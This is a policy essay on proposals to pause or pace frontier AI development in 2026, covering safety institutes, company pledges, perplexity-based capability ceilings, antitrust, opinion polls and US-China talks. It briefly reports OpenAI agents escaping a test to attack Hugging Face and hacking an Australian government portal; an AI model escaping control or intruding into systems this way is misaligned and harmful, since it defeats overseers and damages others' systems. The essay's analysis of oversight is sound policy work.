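Losing researchers is a serious drawback, because people who work next to the developers understand the newest models better and can raise the alarm inside the company. Ho and colleagues suggest that safety researchers hold joint posts at a company and the Project. This seems workable, although a company would be nervous about an employee who spent half the week with its competitors.

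Access to the models is a harder problem, but some kinds of research need less access than others. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions over the internet, without holding a copy. They need a model's parameters to study how it works internally, but Ho and colleagues think they may not need the latest and most sensitive model. Companies could therefore give the institute older models and let it test new ones remotely. This arrangement would be less useful if dangerous behaviour appeared only in the newest models and remote tests could not detect it.

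Developers already do some of this work together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and has an information-sharing agreement, but has published very little about how the sharing works. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models in a pilot. These arrangements cost governments nothing, but they include no Chinese company, and members decide what outsiders see.

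A safety institute can be much smaller than CERN. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes one with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, less than a hundredth of CERN's income. Its model is the early work of RAND, which over some 15 years helped develop the concepts that governments used to manage nuclear weapons, such as deterrence and second-strike capability. An institute like this would need few chips and could start quickly. It might help governments decide what a pause should forbid, but it could not test whether an alignment method worked on a large model.

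Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* concluded that an international body was better suited to research on AI risks than a national one, and looked to both CERN and the UN's climate panel for lessons. The Institute for Progress recommends a less ambitious arrangement, in which existing national AI institutes would collaborate on managing the risks of automated AI research and on verification methods. This would avoid years of treaty negotiations and be useful whether or not a pause followed.

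Research alone would not stop a race. Ho and colleagues rate each function by whether it could help manage geopolitical rivalry. They answer no for safety research, maybe for developing and sharing frontier AI together, and yes only for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If that premise is right, governments should put inspections first.

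It would still make sense to start a safety institute before governments were ready for a pause. Scientists from several countries could learn to work with sensitive models, and governments could find out which security rules and voting arrangements worked in practice. If a pause came later, the institute could take over some of the remaining training chips and become the first preserve.

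## What AI companies have proposed and done

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty or a joint institute, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to. Their later actions are better evidence of their intentions than these statements, because postponing a training run costs a company far more than asking everyone to slow down. But those actions are hard to interpret, because nobody outside a company knows what it would otherwise have done, and most of the facts come from the companies themselves.

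### A conditional promise and a petition

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. The developers would first have to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic promised research and meetings on these questions. It thought pausing alone would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead.

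Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's conditional promise to pause was not a genuine call to slow down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the promise because at least one rival would always refuse. Conditional promises can still build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but this one requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds a way to verify a pause, so outsiders can learn little from it.

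On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI research, not for a pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) gave a slightly later count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

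The signatories disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a comment from one of them, Dean W. Ball, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. A company could therefore meet Ball's standard while moving faster than it does now. The petition didn't commit the signatories' employers to anything, but it is still informative because many of the signatories could see how much research the unreleased models were doing.

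### What the extra time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. In his view, models could not yet act coherently in the world, or deceive and hack to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two things changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Then, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

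An Anthropic co-founder thinks that researchers can now learn a lot from existing models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would want that time used: running the companies more carefully, improving alignment, working out what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

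This is a reasonable account of alignment research, but a pause was meant to allow other work too. Governments didn't need capable models to start registering chips or training inspectors. If they had begun in 2023, some of the tools the July signatories asked for might exist by now.

The argument also supports a longer stop than Amodei wants. If researchers still have so much to learn from current models, they could study them for a year without anyone training a stronger one. Amodei objects to a full pause on other grounds, which he gave in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI could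 not be built safely.

Only the first of these objections depends on who else pauses. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that everyone joined, including China. If so, he disagrees with treaty supporters mainly about whether a treaty is possible. Otherwise, verification would not change his mind, and his reason for thinking that AI can be built safely would matter much more.

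Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting the plan, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

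Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for harm to a company's own customers, but much less so for harm to everyone else, which the company does not pay for unless a court makes it.

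### A speed limit on self-improvement

The November essay proposes five principles for an American law. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes them in detail. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

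The fourth principle, a speed limit, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Under the fifth, the law would either limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities or block any model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a regulator choose the thresholds. That option is closer to a pause than his language suggests, because it would stop a company at a threshold until its safeguards caught up, much as the legal version of coordinated pausing would, although its rivals could continue.

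Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. How much the wait would slow research depends on how much each new model speeds it up. If a new model let a company work 10 percent faster, the company would lose about nine days of work at the old speed during a 90-day wait. If the new model doubled the speed, the company would lose 90 days. The rule would therefore have little effect now and a large one if self-improvement accelerated sharply, which is when Amodei wants it to work. But the company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so the rule would only delay each round of self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's version would last nine months, at least three times as long.

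### Capability ceilings and perplexity

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control a superintelligence far beyond their understanding, even a perfectly aligned one, so they want to limit how far AI can surpass people. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

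To measure capability, OpenAI would combine other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki explained the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. The developer takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual score is the logarithm of perplexity:

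log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better. A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 0.86, the same as if it had given each 0.42. The table converts OpenAI's published scores into these equivalent probabilities, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
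|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New capabilities that nobody can name yet |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Perplexity has two advantages over compute as the measure for this limit. It falls when developers find better training methods, so the limit would not weaken every time someone found a way to use less compute. Developers can also measure it repeatedly during a training run and stop when they reach the limit.

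Its greatest weakness is that, like a limit on pretraining compute, it misses gains from later training and longer reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built a model about as good as GPT-5.2.

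Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's five, scores of 0.8 and 1.0 represent equally good predictions. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided into the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies could measure prediction per byte instead, but they would still need a shared set of test text. OpenAI used its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Under a binding limit, someone other than the developers would have to choose the text, because a company would want a worse score and could get one by choosing text that its model predicted badly.

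Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to produce larger jumps in ability as models approach that minimum. In a series of evenly spaced limits, each step could therefore allow a larger jump in ability than the one before.

OpenAI's plan leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Altman and Brockman did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman called the proposed limit a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he would have a government enforce the limits, while OpenAI would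 rely on agreement among developers.

### What the companies did

| 2026 | Words | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| June–July | Anthropic's conditional promise; employees' petition | None that followed from either |
| September | Amodei's first essay | OpenAI pauses some training; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic discloses a delay in its share prospectus | METR's evaluators start work at Anthropic; Google begins releasing Gemini 4 models |
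| November | Amodei's second essay; OpenAI's proposed ceilings | Anthropic postpones pretraining and releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Google releases its fourth Gemini 4 model |

The first step of Amodei's plan has gone furthest. By mid-October six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had offices, computers and system access at Anthropic, roughly matching those of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest level need permission to publish.

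Amodei models this on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again may hesitate to embarrass it. A law could fix this by letting a regulator assign the evaluators.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier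 models until it got better at detecting misuse. Smaller experiments continued, which Amodei concedes will make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic's other new restraint is a 14-day version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. In the earlier example of a model that speeds up research by 10 percent, the company would lose less than a day and a half of work. Amodei says the period may grow, and he asked Congress to require everyone, including Anthropic, to wait at least four times as long.

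WPXI reported that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay is a real setback if it holds up everything else, but much less of one if the smaller experiments continue to produce improvements that the delayed model can use.

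METR researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's research by examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI's own help. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that a year's progress on benchmarks had matched the previous two years'. At the estimated doubled rate, Anthropic would have to lose about six months of work to bring a year's progress back to the old rate. It has announced a six-week delay to one part of that work. The study ended before the delay began, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

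OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It has not said how long the pause lasted. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, links a pause in some of OpenAI's training to the July incident. Stopping after losing control of a system is sensible, but it is weaker evidence that a company is willing to slow down than stopping before anything goes wrong.

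Google kept releasing models, with four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick, a manager there, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also released new products in September and November despite the calls for pacing, and its prospectus warned investors that those calls did not describe its own development or release timelines. Its releases do not prove that the delay was false, because releases are an imperfect measure of pace and companies may finish training a model months before they sell it.

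### Could anyone outside check the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches raises the same objection to the 14-day rule. Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and it has not promised to publish a record of how it uses each new model during the two weeks.

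There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic said in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that Anthropic postponed something, but finds it suspicious that the delay was presented as a business risk before the shares went on sale and as safety leadership afterwards. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay was published, but this shows little about what the delay costs, because investors already knew about the delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

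The embedded evaluators could verify both measures if Anthropic gave them the training schedule and the records of what each model worked on. But the public may not learn much from this access. Anthropic redacted many of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The concern about helping competitors go faster is a good one, and it would apply to almost any inspection of AI research. It is a reason to let a regulator or other evaluators see the redacted parts in confidence, so that someone besides METR can check its conclusions.

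### Regulatory capture

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping its industry's rules to protect itself from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let incumbents shut out newcomers. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to who would restrain the regulator. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company trying to reach the frontier would eventually face the same testing, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November.

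The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and the public distrusts the industry. Amodei's essays fit his description of a public argument well, but Anthropic's lobbying fits it less well. A draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and it was much weaker than the law Amodei proposed six weeks later. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules.

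Anthropic promised to revise the bill. The November essay says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may be saying one thing publicly and asking for another privately. The next bill it supports in Congress will be better evidence than either essay.

However, a rule that slowed Anthropic's rivals might also reduce the danger, so self-interest does not make the proposals wrong. Lawmakers can judge each provision by its effects. They could reduce incumbents' advantage by having the government pay for testing or by giving newcomers cheaper access to evaluators. Others object that the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes critics who want a ban on AI that people cannot control.

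### Antitrust law

Any agreement to slow down together raises the same antitrust problem as a coordinated pause. The main American law on this is the Sherman Act, and the law that protects joint research shields companies only partly, according to lawyers at Holland & Knight. Federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

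Nine days after Amodei's first essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. Yet the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September.

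AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging", suggesting that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not forbid it.

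Kanter's answer covers only part of what Amodei wants. Companies can probably share information about security flaws, since federal agencies published a policy favouring this in 2014. But the agreements that would slow frontier development concern its pace, the capabilities of models or their release dates, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 policy does not settle whether companies may make them.

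John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down. He says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, so he would have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. Both arguments would be easier to make for a common safety test than for an agreed limit on capability.

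Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before acting on it. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would carry even less legal risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors. This favours Amodei's November plan over OpenAI's voluntary ceilings. Until Congress acts, a company can legally delay its own training if it makes the decision alone.

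## What voters and governments have said and done

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but Congress has passed no law to slow frontier developers. Governments have responded mainly with statements and voluntary agreements. None of the agreements reached in autumn 2026 limits the training of frontier models.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans in three polls since 2023 have supported or accepted slower AI development. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In May 2025, 77 percent of people in another poll said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).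 In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66 percent agreed that AI needs to slow down, according to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that later sued to stop frontier development.

Poll answers about the pace of AI depend on the choices people are given. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, asked almost the same question seven months apart. In Pew's poll, 63 percent said "too quickly", 19 percent said about the right pace, 2 percent said "too slowly" and 16 percent were not sure. In AP-NORC's, 64 percent said too quickly, 27 percent said about right and 8 percent said too slowly, with almost nobody undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because the "too quickly" share barely differed,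 people who are unsure seem to choose the present pace or a faster one when they have to choose, so campaigners should not count them as supporters of a slowdown.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 percent of respondents supported pausing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until there were stronger regulations. The question included the statement that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause", but no opposing experts or costs, so the result probably shows support near its highest. Reuters and Ipsos asked more neutrally whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 percent said good and 13 percent said bad, leaving about a third with no opinion.

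AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the clearest evidence on how wording affects support for a ban. Likely voters chose between policies for the most advanced AI, including a temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. Support for the ban fell from 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation (17 percent) to 21 percent when it was mandatory safety standards (66 percent). The alternatives also differed in appeal. The standards included protection against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left users alone responsible for illegal activity.

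In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent of voters both agreed with that statement and preferred standards to a ban. These voters may have expected standards to stop dangerous models, or thought that smarter-than-human AI was much further off than the next model. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. A campaigner and an opponent could both truthfully cite this survey of 1,007 voters, the campaigner using the 82 percent figure and the opponent the 21 percent.

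Poll results on competition with China are mixed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development and 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) also found that voters generally chose safety rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But most people in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted to slow down. Very few wanted to stop. The United States could slow down and still develop AI faster than China if its slowdown was small or if China slowed down too, but none of these questions was about a pause that China would join.

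Opinion in other rich countries looks similar. In mid-September 2026, the firm Public First polled Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States for Politico. In each country, 45 to 51 percent wanted a pause on more powerful systems and 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. At least 55 percent in every country saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue.

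| Date | Pollster | Sample | Choice | More cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Aug 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 US adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% | 16% |
| Dec 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 US voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults | Too quickly, or right pace/too slowly | 63% | 21% |
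| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Sept 2026 | Public First | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause, or continue | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| Sept 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | Slowing down is good, or bad | 55% | 13% |
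| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC | US adults | Too fast, or right pace/too slow | 64% | 35% |

Which age group is more concerned also depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether voters were more excited or more concerned about AI, 41 percent of those under 35 were more concerned, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young people may like the technology more but still want it to arrive more slowly.

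AI researchers were much more divided, at least in 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Because of that assumption, fear of losing to a rival cannot explain the support for a faster pace. But AI systems did little AI research in 2023, so researchers might answer differently now. The AI employees' petition of July 2026 doesn't show whether they would, because people who disagreed with it didn't sign.

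### What polls leave out

None of these respondents had lost a job, a service or part of their savings to a pause. How much they would lose depends on the pause's terms. Under the MIRI treaty, people could keep using existing models, and investors, chip makers and AI developers would suffer first. The September moratorium call would also require companies to withdraw models, which could affect the 48 percent of voters in the Fox poll who used AI at least once a month.

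How long a "temporary" pause would last also depends on the condition for ending it. Verasight asked about a pause until governments passed stronger regulations, which they could do within a year or two. The AI Policy Institute's version required proof that more powerful systems were safe, which might take decades of research. A more useful poll would tell people how long a pause might last, whether China had joined and how the pause might affect the economy, although people are not very good at predicting how they would react to a recession.

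Polls about AI don't make respondents rank it against other concerns. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Most respondents also called economic growth highly important. They did not have to choose between the two, but a government that imposed a pause might have to.

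### Washington's voluntary accord

Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) also quoted him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

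On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the executives promised. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and so would an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

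Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It contains no penalties and does not specify who would choose the auditors or what standards they would use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company could therefore hire an auditor who examined very little. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which trains its own models, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

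The accord does not limit training. A company could follow all four steps and still train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. Good auditors might discover that the company's controls had failed, but nothing in the accord would force it to stop training.

### What Chinese officials and scholars said

Some accounts misreported China's reaction to Amodei's essay. Alberto wrote that President Xi Jinping had called it a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The ministry used those words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to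 US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) shows that the ministry was replying to an American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

The official reply to Amodei was milder. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI, but he neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown. Xi had already given a speech, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", at a conference in Shanghai in July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

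Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political system, and that certain countries and organisations could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks. Beijing takes some AI risks seriously, but a government that mainly fears foreign AI has as much reason to speed up its own AI development as to agree to a pause.

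Chinese commentators pointed out a contradiction in Amodei's plan. The plan eventually depends on China's cooperation, but Amodei also wanted export controls and other measures that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang raised this objection in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. In the same article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to chips. Amodei could answer that export controls give China a reason to bargain, but someone would then have to offer to relax them.

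Others doubted that anyone meant to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that companies wanted others to slow down while they themselves kept going. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, also suspected commercial motives, but thought the US and China could compete in AI and still share safety rules. The Global Times, a state newspaper, chose whom to quote, so these comments are better evidence of which arguments it wanted to print than of what Chinese experts think.

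Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responds to Anthropic's conditional promise in June and examines whether a pause could work. The analysts raise three practical problems: developers can train models secretly in private data centres, the technology would change several times during negotiations, and thousands of start-ups and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement. Few of those groups could afford frontier training, so the last problem matters more for research on better methods. The analysts also think Anthropic's plans to sell shares gave it a reason to advertise how powerful its models were.

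### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and begin a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described the results in similar terms.

A hotline between two governments could help if an AI agent from one country broke into important systems in the other. OpenAI's agents had already hacked an Australian government data portal, and a similar intrusion between rivals might look like a deliberate attack. For the hotline to work, the governments would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. Checking whether the other side is telling the truth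 about what its AI did would also be much harder than checking whether it answers the call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more broadly that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026) gives both accounts, and only Bessent's mentions the military.

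This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector could watch an officer approve a target without knowing whether the officer had considered it or just accepted the software's recommendation.

Neither meeting produced a limit on training, a compute threshold or a plan to inspect data centres. Bessent said that American restrictions on advanced chips would stay. Before the November meeting, he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. Such a comparison could be useful for a pause that starts when a model fails a test. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

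### Appeals from other governments and a lawsuit

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It was endorsed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

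Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. It is not binding and sets no thresholds. A dangerous model would lead to a meeting, where governments would still have to decide whether to stop anything. The signatories have some leverage over the chip supply through the German mirror maker Zeiss, but they did not propose using it.

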